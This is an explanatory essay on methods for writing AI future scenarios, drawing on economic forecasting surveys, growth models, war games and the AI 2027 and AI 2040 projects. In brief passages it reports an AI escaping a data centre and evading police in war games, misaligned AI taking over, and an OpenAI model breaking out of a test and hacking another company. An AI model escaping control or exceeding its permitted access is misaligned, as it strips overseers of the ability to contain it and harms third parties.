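The model probably understates some of the harm to workers. It leaves out the fall in spending when many people lose their jobs, and it treats a clerk who becomes a care aide as earning the full wage immediately. It also leaves out advanced robots, which could compete with the care aide, and most of the ways faster research could lead to still better AI. Robots and better AI are among the main reasons other economists and forecasters expect much faster growth.

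### What economists forecast

The typical economist surveyed for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) expected far less change than in the extreme scenario. The survey collected forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. It took eight hours on average to complete, and the experts received $100 an hour.

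The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, most of whom did not take part. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, calls the participants "leading economists", but only two came from the sample of well-known economists such as Nobel laureates. Of the others, 24 work on AI and 43 on growth and technological change. Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers by experience and location to match the people they had invited.

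Participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030.

- In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, does half of the freelance programming jobs that would take a person a day, and unloads dishwashers in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario, it does almost all five-day freelance programming jobs, runs laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells, and drives taxis anywhere a human can.
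- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

The scenarios describe what AI can do, regardless of how many people use it. An ability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person.

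On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 12.6% and the public gave it 18.1%. Everyone then forecast the US economy, both overall and assuming rapid progress. In the table, the second number in each pair is the forecast if progress is rapid. Labor force participation, the share of adults working or looking for work, was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

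| Median forecast | Annual growth, 2025–2029 | Annual growth, 2045–2049 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.5% | 61.0% / 59.1% | 58.3% / 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% / 3.7% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 61.1% / 60.0% | 60.0% / 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 62.0% / 59.0% | 58.2% / 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% / 3.5% | 2.8% / 4.5% | 62.0% / 60.6% | 60.0% / 57.7% |

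Even if robots could work in any factory, the median economist expected annual growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s, below the 4.06% average of 1951–1973. But an extra percentage point of growth compounds, and Karger and colleagues calculate that the economy of 2050 would be 25% larger with rapid progress than in the economists' overall forecast.

The economists expected unemployment of only 6% in 2050 with rapid progress, despite the large fall in participation. People who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed, so a scenario that includes only the unemployment rate could miss them. Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI by comparing participation in 2050 under slow progress (59.2%) and rapid progress (55.0%). They warn that those two worlds would probably differ in other ways too.

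The median economist also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of wealth in 2050 if progress is rapid, up from 71% in 2023. Median household income would still rise, to $100,000 in real terms. The economists expected office and professional jobs to keep about a fifth of the labor force, care and service jobs to grow to 57%, and industrial and skilled trades to shrink to 8%. In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, by contrast, tradespeople gain because robots do not improve much. A scenario writer who leaves out robots may therefore be wrong about which workers gain.

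The forecasts have wide intervals around their medians. For growth in the late 2040s with rapid progress, the economists' median 10th and 90th percentiles were 1.0% and 7.0%, and the AI experts' were 2.3% and 9.3%. For labor force participation in 2050, the economists' interval ran from 45.5% to 61%. At the lower end, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce.

Economists who expected capable AI but ordinary growth mostly explained it by slow adoption, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. They pointed to the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. They also cited shortages of energy and chips, trade wars, and an ageing population. Some of these obstacles will probably be real, but the survey displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues accept that participants may have kept their forecasts too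 close to it.

The survey also covered six policies. The policy most economists supported was retraining for displaced workers (71.8%), which they thought would raise participation in 2030 by a percentage point if progress is rapid. Only 13.7% of economists supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 57.1% of the public, although economists thought it would raise participation more than any of the other policies.

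### AI now and the survey's scenarios

By December 2026, AI had gone well beyond the slow scenario in some fields. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days. In Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040*, one researcher said they would not be that surprised if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis within five years, and AI proved it in November 2026. In mathematics, at least, AI is already doing something like the research in the rapid scenario.

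AI is further behind in ordinary paid work and robotics. Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 matched or beat human professionals on 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so it is still far from outperforming every freelancer. When Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid robot, the best succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Progress so far therefore fits no single scenario, but with four years left, the 38.6% chance that economists gave to slow progress looks too high.

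Assigning a higher probability to rapid progress may not change economists' forecasts much. Karger and colleagues compared their results with those of another panel in February 2026, which thought rapid progress more likely but made nearly the same economic forecasts.

### What the forecasters disagree about

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Cunningham (2025) argued that people disagree about the economy mainly because they disagree about how good AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by combining the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029 into one distribution and dividing its variance into four parts, treating slow and moderate progress as one scenario.

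| Source of variance in growth forecasts | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the effects of AI therefore accounted for about 50 times as much of the variance as disagreement about its progress. For participation in 2050, the two shares were 39.7% and 0.2%, respectively. But most of the variance in the growth forecasts came from economists' uncertainty about their own answers.

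AI progress accounts for a small share of the variance partly because the economists expected it to make little difference to growth. With two scenarios, the variance between them is p(1 − p)g², where p is the chance of rapid progress and g is the percentage points it adds to growth. With p at 0.14 and g at 1, this is 0.12, or about 5% of the total variance of 2.23. If the economists had expected rapid progress to add 10 points, the same p would have given a variance of 12, more than five times that from everything else combined.

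The result is good evidence about these economists, but Cunningham could still be right about a wider debate that includes people who expect explosive growth. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may also have imagined different kinds of AI under the same label. Bayesian Investor adds that the distinction between capability and adoption makes less sense after ten years, when AI could be running the companies that adopt it.

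### The case for explosive growth

In most economic models, the number of workers depends on population, which grows slowly. If machines could do all the work, people could use part of each year's output to build more machines, which would produce more output the next year. The yearly growth rate would then equal the share of output reinvested, multiplied by yearly output per dollar of capital, minus the depreciation rate.

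Suppose people reinvest 25% of output, each dollar of capital produces 29 cents a year, and 5% of capital wears out annually. The economy then grows by about 2% a year. If each dollar of robots and chips instead produced a dollar of output a year, and people reinvested 37% of it, growth would be 32% with the same rate of wear. These invented numbers show why the argument depends so heavily on how quickly machines can pay for themselves. If the machines also improved technology, each dollar would produce more over time and growth would accelerate. Trammell and Korinek review models of this kind in *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*.

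Economists have taken explosive growth from AI seriously for years without becoming confident in it. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, found explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain. Erdil and Besiroglu reached a similar view in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), provided that AI can broadly substitute for human labor. They thought whether it happens would depend on regulation, physical bottlenecks, the speed of automation and the value of superhuman abilities.

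Epoch AI built *GATE* (2025) to explore the question. It combines a model of how computing power and algorithms improve AI, a model of how AI automates work, and a growth model in which people choose how much to invest. Users can change the assumptions and run it. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Epoch AI reports that the results made explosive growth seem possible in a wider range of scenarios than its researchers had expected.

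In the same simulations, the best level of AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, more than 80% of that year's US GDP. Five of the largest American technology companies together spent about $448 billion on capital projects that year, by an Epoch estimate that Karger and colleagues cite. It seems likelier that the model leaves out some of the reasons nobody could usefully spend so much so quickly than that investors were missing an extraordinary opportunity. Epoch AI recognises that adding bottlenecks makes the results less extreme, but that at some point the researchers may just be choosing the answer they want.

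Actual investment suggests a smaller boom. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on AI economics, summarises research which calculated that AI companies, if they are investing rationally, must expect GDP to rise by between 5 and 58 percentage points by 2030. It treats 5 as the most useful figure because the higher ones require further speculative booms in productivity.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is far more dramatic, even though governments in the scenario deliberately delay superintelligence until 2040. World GDP grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s in its economic model, according to a footnote that one reader quotes. The figure appears in the footnote as "200x orders of magnitude", presumably by mistake. That is growth of about 70% a year, with output doubling every 16 months. If different kinds of work are needed in fixed proportions and the human workforce stays the same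 size, such growth is possible only if at most 0.5% of today's work still needs people working at today's speed. The average person's wealth also rises 200-fold in the scenario, but only because a "Citizen's Dividend" shares out the gains.

The blogger at Bayesian Investor took part in the survey by Karger and colleagues and found the other answers shocking. In a related survey in early February 2026, the blogger had predicted median US growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, with a 10th percentile of 11% and a 90th percentile of 85%. The blogger gave a 49% chance to rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, but expected machines to replace most human labor during the 2030s even if progress was only moderate. After that, the blogger expected growth to depend on something like how fast factories can build robots.

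Over twenty years, growth of 2.5% a year makes an economy 1.6 times as large, while growth of 32% a year makes it almost 260 times as large. The blogger's own interval runs from 8-fold to about 220,000-fold growth. Someone who gives such a wide range strongly believes the future will be strange, but says little about what it will be like. The blogger also suspects that people will have lost interest in GDP by 2050.

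Bayesian Investor's best argument against the survey is that many participants seem to have imagined AI improving until 2030 and then stopping. If AI can already do most cognitive and physical work in 2030, forecasters need a reason why it would take more than twenty years to affect growth much. Slow adoption is a reasonable explanation for a small effect in 2030 but a weaker one for 2050. But explosive growth requires machines to do nearly everything, including building mines, power stations and more machines, and it requires governments to allow this. A writer setting a scenario in 2033 can probably leave the argument about 2050 unresolved, but has to decide whether robots are already building robot factories.

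### Threshold 2030

Models produce totals but show little about which industries will change or why. The Threshold 2030 conference tried to fill in those details by asking economists to imagine future worlds in detail. For the conference, Convergence Analysis and the forecasting platform Metaculus brought 30 economists, AI policy experts and forecasters to Boston for two days in October 2024.

The organisers gave attendees three levels of AI for 2030. The lowest was a better version of the language models of the time. The middle one outperformed people on 95% of well-defined tasks but still needed supervision. The highest could replace a person in almost any job that involves thinking. For the writing exercises, they had to set aside their own views about which level was likely and describe what would follow from each. An economist who thinks powerful AI is decades away can still describe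 what would happen to wages if it came, and may do that better than people who expect it soon.

The attendees wrote more than 100 pages about jobs, prices, inequality, law and government. Their accounts ranged from modest unemployment with the weakest AI to 40% unemployment and a universal basic income with the strongest. They expected prices to fall sooner for digital services than for goods that need scarce physical resources. Many thought skilled physical work and prestigious jobs would change less than transport and technology.

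On the second day, five groups drew causal diagrams that connected measurable quantities to large economic outcomes. One chain ran from the length of clinical trials, through the rules for testing drugs found with AI, to total factor productivity. A chain like this helps in writing a scenario because it shows where a delay would occur. If AI designs drugs in a week but trials still take years, a scenario set two years later should not have many new medicines on sale. The groups also predicted the values of these quantities in 2030, assuming the strongest AI.

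The attendees' ordinary forecasts for 2030 described much less change than their stories. They expected 9% fewer programmers, 6% more physicians and a stable labor share of GDP. The forecasts and stories can be consistent, because the forecasts reflected what attendees thought would happen, while the stories assumed a given level of AI. But the attendees didn't forecast the same outcomes for each story's world, so nobody could tell how much of the gap came from doubts that AI would reach that level and how much from doubts about its effects. Karger and colleagues later asked for both ordinary forecasts and forecasts that assumed a given level of AI.

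## Working out politics, institutions and daily life

An economic model can estimate how many office workers will lose their jobs by 2030, but not whether Congress will pay them an income or what a family will do when nobody in it has to go to work. A writer can work these out by starting with what is already settled about the year, asking how each important person or organisation would respond to each milestone, and then following one household or workplace through the result.

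### What is already settled

People already know a lot about 2033. Americans will elect a president in November 2028 and again in November 2032, and the winner of the 2032 election will take office on January 20, 2033. Under current rules, federal tax returns will be due on April 18, because a holiday in Washington, D.C., moves the usual deadline. Everyone who will be old enough to vote is already alive. A worker who is 60 now will be 67. If a hospital takes seven years to plan, finance and build, a city that wants a new one by the end of 2033 has to start now.

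Some of these facts could change more easily than others. Nobody can change how old the worker will be. Changing the length of a president's term would take a constitutional amendment, but Congress could move the tax deadline with an ordinary law. Congress set the 2025 tax deduction for tips to expire after 2028, and it could extend that too. Construction might speed up if AI handled the permits or robots did the building. So it helps to note next to each item what would have to happen for it to change.

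The calendar also affects how politicians can respond to a milestone. Suppose that in February 2029 a company builds AI that can do nearly all office work. A president has just taken office, and voters can't choose another for almost four years. If the company builds the same AI in September 2032 instead, the news comes during a presidential campaign, and both candidates have to promise something within days.

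### How each actor would respond

For each milestone, the writer asks what the relevant people and organisations know, what they want, what they can legally do and how long it would take. It makes sense to start with what they know, because an AI company may keep its best system to itself for months.

A scenario that gives the whole AI industry a single opinion can miss how companies' interests diverge. In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview about writing scenarios, Daniel Kokotajlo describes an unpublished scenario he wrote while working at OpenAI, in which one company pulled ahead by automating its research. He realised that the companies a few months behind would then have a reason to call for regulation and transparency, because they were no longer winning.

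An institution's decision can also fail at several points. An early draft of *AI 2027* had California's SB 1047 passing. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to take safety precautions. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Suppose a writer gives another bill an 80% chance of passing the legislature, a 60% chance of being signed and a 75% chance of surviving in court. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of all three is 36%.

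The published version of *AI 2027* has essentially no meaningful regulation of AI. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that this was a guess based on the available signs. That guess has started to look doubtful. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the US government's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier, and that it slowed AI down.

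Kokotajlo and his co-authors handled elections more casually than technology. They worried at first about having to predict the 2024 winner, then realised they would publish after the vote. For 2028 they wrote that Vice President JD Vance wins. They had asked congressional staff and people at Washington think tanks, but nobody knew, and Kokotajlo isn't confident that Vance will even run. Jasmine Sun, the interviewer, pointed out that *AI 2027* came with detailed forecasts of computing power and timelines but nothing similar for politics.

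This imbalance partly reflects a belief about how much AI will matter. On Lawfare's *Scaling Laws*, a podcast about AI and law, Kokotajlo explained that AI becomes so important in the scenario that everything else gets "steamrolled", and the history of the world becomes the history of AI. If so, most political detail hardly matters, but the committee's membership matters a great deal because its vote decides between the two endings of *AI 2027*.

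### War games

An author who plays every part tends to give each character the response that suits the plot. One way around this is a war game, in which different people play governments, companies and AI systems, and respond to one another turn by turn. A player trying to win for China has a reason to look for moves that the author would not have considered.

When Kokotajlo and his co-authors reached the most extreme events of 2027 in their draft of *AI 2027*, they stopped writing, played several war games, and used what happened as inspiration. They considered turning one game directly into the scenario but wrote their own instead. More than 100 people then commented on the draft.

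Kokotajlo's favourite discovery from the games is the lie detector. In one game, the players had AI that was somewhat better than human researchers and thought about 50 times as fast, and someone suggested using it to build a polygraph that worked. The organisers decided this was probably possible. The president's advisers had been asking how they could know China would keep to a treaty, and China's advisers had the same worry about the United States. With the lie detector, each side could question the other's leaders every day about whether any of their people were cheating, which made a treaty much easier to agree on.

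The president then used the same device to test officials' loyalty. Several turned out to have been pretending, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Before that game, the team hadn't thought about lie detectors. Someone who only extrapolated capability trends might have predicted the device, but probably not that it would make a treaty possible and destabilize a government within months.

The team had run about 100 exercises by July 2026, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo. Most begin a few months before AI automates AI research. Players do what they think their actor would realistically do, and six or seven turns cover about a year. Usually the United States and China race each other, as do the American companies, while the president and the companies struggle for control. Other countries notice late. The public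 becomes very angry but achieves little. Leaders often reverse course after something alarming, such as an AI escaping from a data centre, but usually too late.

Three or four games reached the same odd position. Governments had shut down most of the world's data centres under an international agreement, the United States or China had a small secret project, and a rogue AI was moving from laptop to laptop to avoid the police. The players ran out of time before finding out what happened next.

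These results help show what could happen, but not how likely it is. The person playing the AI decides whether it is on humanity's side, and that choice largely determines the ending. The organisers also choose the starting point. The games resemble *AI 2027* because the team ran some of them while writing it, as Kokotajlo acknowledges. The public's weakness in the games could be a real finding, but it would also appear in any game that gave unions, churches and parents nothing to do.

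People can also ignore a good war game. On Lawfare, Kokotajlo recalled that in a Japanese war game before the Battle of Midway in 1942, an officer playing the Americans placed their fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese fleet. The planners dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans would not know they were coming. The Americans did know, and in the real battle they did much the same thing as the officer.

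### *AI 2040: Plan A*

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far to work out the institutions. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the EA Forum lists its authors as Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. Like *AI 2027*, *Plan A* has dated chapters and long supplements, but it is a recommendation, not a forecast. Its premise is that AI companies would build superintelligence in 2030 if nobody stopped them. In the plan, the American and Chinese governments instead agree to slow down, open their AI research to each other, and let other companies and countries catch up.

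| Period | What happens in *AI 2040* |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Congress passes modest reforms, including an AI Transparency Act |
| 2028 | AI dominates the presidential election, and the scenario leaves the winner open |
| 2029 | The United States and China make a deal, and AI development stops for about six months |
| Early 2030s | Companies build better AI under a limit that both governments raise together |
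| Mid-2030s | AI matches top human experts in nearly every field, and governments hold it there |
| 2036–2037 | Only 8% of Americans still have jobs |
| 2040 | Governments give AI the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows |

The scenario describes the choices any 2028 candidate would face, so it doesn't have to predict the winner. Plan D is to race as fast as possible. Plan C is to slow down by a few months while staying ahead of China, and Plan B adds an effort to hold China back, possibly by sabotage. Plan S is to shut AI development down. Plan A is the negotiated slowdown. The new president carries out whichever plan they campaigned on.

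In the scenario, most people live on a Citizen's Dividend after they lose their jobs. The government funds it with most of the fees from permits to use computing power and robots, according to Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab*, which quotes the scenario. Webull puts the first payment at $45,000 per person in 2032. But in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, puts the dividend at $25,000 a year in 2033, rising to $1.6 million in 2035.

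Alexander's figures imply a 64-fold increase in the dividend in two years. Yet governments in the scenario limit economic growth to one doubling a year, which would make the economy only four times as large. Both could be true, because the scenario ties the dividend to computing power, which can grow faster than everything else, and Alexander adjusts the dollars for extreme deflation. But then a reader can infer very little about a household's life from $1.6 million. Describing what the money buys would be clearer. Kokotajlo does some of this for 80,000 Hours, describing cheap goods and new apartment buildings that robots put up within a few years. Robots couldn't make more room on a particular street, so a flat next door to one's parents might still be expensive.

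Kokotajlo is less sure about social life. He expects today's political factions to break up, new ones to form around different issues, and some ideologies to disappear. AI may think 100 times as fast as people, but people will still change their minds at their own speed. He therefore expects social change to be very fast by human standards but slow by AI standards.

None of the authors thinks this future is likely. 80,000 Hours reports that they give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance. A Lawfare interviewer noted that Kokotajlo had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18%, and cut his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20%, after an OpenAI model broke out of a test and hacked another company. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the authors' analysis gives a deal roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired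 within ten years. If governments have a 10% chance of adopting the plan, the chance that they adopt it and it survives mostly intact is about 5%. Even with Plan A, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

### Whether the plan assumes the politics it needs

Friedman's main objection is that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on. An American president would have to direct private companies, get money from Congress, win in court and, for a formal treaty, persuade the Senate. China would have to open sensitive research to outsiders. Friedman thinks the plan gives each country the other's strengths, so that America can command its industry and China becomes easy to audit. Chinese leaders might also fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI that they control.

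Alexander concedes part of this on Astral Codex Ten, where he says that America is wise "by narrative fiat" while other countries have to behave believably. He thinks China would accept because it is losing the race and an enforced tie would help it. The scenario explains the political will at home partly by having voters and politicians come to trust AI forecasters. Alexander calls this an excuse. It is one of the weaker parts of the plan, since the public would have to trust AI's advice about how to control AI.

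Mowshowitz answers that political will can appear suddenly. Few people in January 2020 would have predicted lockdowns, vaccine mandates and trillions of dollars in payments. Kokotajlo similarly told 80,000 Hours that people in Washington know what is feasible now but are not good at predicting what will be feasible after AI has changed the world.

Covid is good evidence that a frightened government can spend money and restrict its own citizens. It is weaker evidence for *AI 2040*, because those measures were mostly temporary and did not require a rival's cooperation. A deal signed in 2029 would have to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. If each had a 20% chance of producing a president who abandoned it, the deal would have a 64% chance of surviving both. Alexander mentions the nuclear agreement with Iran, which lasted barely two years. The team has also seen this problem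 in war games. The ten or so games that began with the two countries already interested in a deal went much better on average, but in roughly two of them a new administration removed the limits and misaligned AI took over.

Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to do the same. This would make American promises more credible, and regulation would start sooner. His median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, before the deal in the scenario begins. The new order answers some of Friedman's criticism, because Friedman also wants domestic laws that can survive a change of leadership, along with narrow agreements that countries can expand later.

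A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement noticed that none of the five plans includes nationalising the AI companies. If voters are frightened and angry at these companies, candidates will compete to offer the simplest solution, and a government takeover is one of the simplest. The reader points out that the United States once banned alcohol. A war game with an ambitious presidential candidate might have produced nationalisation as a response.

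Richard Ngo, who helped critique the scenario before publication, calls it an optimistic forecast. According to Mowshowitz, Ngo complains that readers can't tell which parts the authors want and which they included for realism. Ngo also suggested removing the dates. Mowshowitz disagrees, because critics would then have complained that there weren't any.

Kokotajlo accepts that the scenario could have been clearer. He told 80,000 Hours that, apart from the main recommendations, which are listed in a supplement, everything in it is a prediction of what would happen if governments followed them. But some details combine prediction and recommendation. The authors recommend paying a dividend and sharing it with people abroad. In the scenario, foreigners receive less than Americans because the authors think that is what would happen, though they wrote that they would prefer equal payments in the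 long run. Readers can't tell this from the two amounts alone. Writers could avoid this problem by labelling each political event as scheduled, predicted, recommended or assumed.

Ngo also thinks that writing so much about a race with China in the scenario makes one more likely. Kokotajlo replied on Lawfare that the team was trying to meet policymakers where they are, but that Ngo might be right.

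### Attitudes that change

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the related criticism that AI scenarios extend trends in technology and economics but take people's present attitudes for granted. Jedlička mainly targets two accounts of "gradual disempowerment", in which AI slowly takes over the economy, culture and government. Jedlička argues that both describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, as if each harm could only lead to more harm. People might instead organise, refuse to use the technology or vote for someone who promises to ban it.

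People also respond to what they expect. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect powerful AI. Students could abandon a profession, or workers could strike, years before AI could do the work.

The criticism applies only partly to *AI 2040*, which describes new ideologies and a public that demands action. It applies better to *AI 2027*, in which politics mostly follows the technology. Jedlička's argument is conceptual, and the paper uses historical examples to suggest possibilities, not to measure them. The argument gives a writer good reason to have people's attitudes change in a scenario, but no way to know which attitudes will change, or when. One reasonable response is to write the same year twice, with the same AI but different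 public attitudes.

### Following one workplace

A day-in-the-life account is a good way to check whether all this fits together. Kokotajlo recalls a workshop at AI Impacts, a small think tank, where people spent a few hours writing stories about the future. Some wrote dated timelines, while others invented a character and described an ordinary day, perhaps with an AI husband in 2035. Kokotajlo prefers timelines. He told jasmi.news that most fiction is dangerous to learn from because its writers aren't trying to represent reality accurately.

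A timeline can list one summit after another without explaining how people pay their rent. A timeline and an account of one character's day work best together, with the timeline written first. Every detail of the day should then follow from something in the timeline. If the character has no job but lives comfortably, the timeline should include a law that gives them an income and the vote that passed it.

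This illustration, which is not a forecast, follows an examiner in a federal tax office in an American city who is 58 now and will be 65 in 2033. Its two versions use the 25th and 75th percentile dates from the invented forecast, January 2030 and October 2038. As in the payroll clerk's story, AI takes about three years to spread after it first exists in a laboratory.

In both versions, tax returns are due on April 18, 2033, and a president has taken office that January. The office is also still checking what people earned in 2030, because the tax agency generally has three years after someone files a return to claim more tax.

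In the early-arrival scenario, the AI company keeps its system for its own research during most of 2030, and few voters have used it by the congressional elections that November. Accountants get it in 2031, but the tax office has to wait for a contract and a security review, so for a year taxpayers have much better AI than the government. They use it to dispute every letter the office sends, and the backlog grows to 14 months. Wages are shrinking as a source of tax revenue, and in 2032 Congress passes a tax on computing power. After an AI at another agency sends thousands of wrong bills, Congress also requires a human to sign any demand for more than $10,000.

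By April 2033 the office has 15 employees instead of 90. The examiner arrives at nine and signs about 200 letters that AI has written, reading perhaps ten of them. Many are bills for tax on 2030 salaries from jobs that no longer exist. A former paralegal comes to the front desk with one of these bills and asks how to pay it out of a federal benefit. The examiner's wife was a paralegal too, and has been at home since 2031. They have more money than they expected, but she has started going to the library every morning because she can't stand the quiet at home.

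**Late arrival.** The office has 70 employees, mainly because it hasn't replaced people who retired. AI drafts the letters and flags suspicious returns, but it makes enough mistakes that the examiner still checks each case. The new president campaigned on housing and the cost of elder care, and nobody in Congress has proposed a tax on computing power. The examiner's wife still works as a paralegal and complains about the software. The examiner plans to work until 67 for a full Social Security pension, and spends lunch on the phone arranging a carer for a 91-year-old father.

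The human signature in the early version depends on public distrust of AI. If people had instead come to trust AI more than officials, perhaps because it answered at once and admitted its mistakes, Congress would have had little reason to require a signature, and the office might have closed in 2032. If distrust had been much stronger, Congress might have banned AI from assessing taxes, and the office would be hiring. AI arrives in January 2030 in all three cases, but the examiner could be signing letters, out of work or training new staff.

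## Writing the future history

A writer who has milestones, a rough economy and a list of how each actor might respond still has to turn them into a text. This has taken some people three hours and others more than half a year.

### Three hours to two days

Kokotajlo has run exercises in which people spend three hours writing a scenario and a fourth reading one another's. He told jasmi.news that at one of them, the organisers printed the scenarios and taped them to a wall in order from the fastest future to the slowest. People could walk along the wall and see whose future looked like theirs.

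AI Impacts, the think tank whose workshop produced both timelines and day-in-the-life stories, added criticism to the process. In its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), writers draft a vignette (a short, concrete scenario) and ask others whether it is realistic. They revise it and ask again until the complaints about realism die down. *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, the announcement of a two-day online workshop in June 2021, gives examples of useful complaints, such as asking whether the US government would do something at that point, or why and how twenty nations would promise each other not to build AI agents. The organisers, Katja Grace and Kokotajlo, told people that they didn't need literary merit or realistic views, since the criticism would improve whatever they wrote. Anyone who didn't want to write could come just to criticise.

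AI Impacts wanted to check whether abstract views about AI have a plausible concrete version, especially theories of how AI could cause extinction and proposals for preventing it. For example, someone who believes that regulators will cope has to describe how they would do it. AI Impacts also hoped that writers would develop better intuitions and notice recurring themes, and that a varied collection of vignettes would make people's thinking about the future less biased. The method does little for that last aim. AI Impacts had no systematic way of choosing which scenarios people wrote, so the mix of stories would mostly reflect what the volunteers found interesting.

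The rule for stopping also has a weakness. Critics can stop complaining because the story is plausible, or because they share the writer's assumptions. If the critics are all AI researchers, for example, they will probably notice an impossible training run but miss a hospital budget that couldn't work.

*Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings* (2024), by Lifland and his fellow organisers, describes a more structured version. Participants wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence, then reviewed one another's scenarios in groups of three. Reviewers said when they would expect superintelligence if the scenario had come true up to a given stage. This helps locate disagreements. For example, if a reviewer's median is 2045 after the second stage and 2030 after the third, the writer and reviewer should discuss the third stage.

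Nearly all of the 23 people who returned a feedback form said the workshop was a good use of their time, and they generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. Lifland thought the workshop mostly got people to do something they had already wanted to do. This feedback is not evidence that their forecasts improved. Another group reused the format and added forecasts of seven AI benchmarks, but its organisers later thought about three would have been better.

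### One year at a time

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) began as a few hours of writing at the AI Impacts workshop. He roughly guesses that turning it into a blog post took half his working time for two months. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote a history of 2023 on that assumption, and continued in the same way, so each year's forecast is conditional on the earlier ones.

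Kokotajlo set the rule because most authors write stories backwards. They know how the story will end and arrange events to get there, whereas real events aren't arranged to entertain anyone or prove a point. He also quoted Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, asking for a history that gave world GDP for every year until AI began improving explosively. Shlegeris didn't know how to write a consistent one unless the takeoff was ridiculously fast.

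The rule made the work slow and rather humbling. Kokotajlo had to make up many details, and repeatedly asking himself what would really happen made it "painfully obvious" how little he knew. Several times an event seemed implausible to him, but he couldn't think of anything better and moved on.

But the rule also led Kokotajlo to consider what chatbots should say about their feelings, a subject he says he would not otherwise have thought about. By 2026 in the story, hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, so millions of times a day somebody asks one about its feelings. Companies have to decide how it should answer. Some train their chatbots to deny having feelings, but users find this boring and invent ways around it. The companies settle for having the chatbot give a disclaimer first, after which it can talk about its feelings as much as the user likes. Kokotajlo arrived at this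 scenario by repeatedly asking how people would react to the previous year's technology.

On the EA Forum he gave the post a longer title, *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*. His median for AI was then about 2029, but as the story developed, AI seemed about to take over, and in his unfinished draft it did so in 2027. He found takeover hard to write about, so he published the years up to 2026 and never finished the rest. He later noted that many readers who expected AI to take more than twenty years had thought the story was about right. They hadn't noticed that, in his view, the world it described was about a year from catastrophe. A writer who stops early can prevent this misunderstanding by adding a sentence about what comes next.

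### How a team wrote *AI 2027*

Half-time work for two months is about one month of full-time work. Kokotajlo estimates that *AI 2027* took five people more than half a year, at least thirty times as much.

Only Kokotajlo and Lifland worked on the scenario for the first couple of months, before the team grew. The team lost a lot of work by throwing away its first full draft, but writers who have reached an ending know which early events mattered and which led nowhere. The draft that became the published scenario dates from December 2024. The team sent it out for comments several times, with the largest round at the end of that month. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, the more than 100 commenters included dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens of technical experts. Addressing the comments and building the website took a couple of months.

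The team wrote the first ending, in which the companies race ahead, by following its guesses without planning the outcome. It wrote the second, which took several attempts, because it wanted a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The second ending therefore shows what the writers thought would have to go right. Readers who treat both endings as the same kind of forecast will probably find the second too reassuring.

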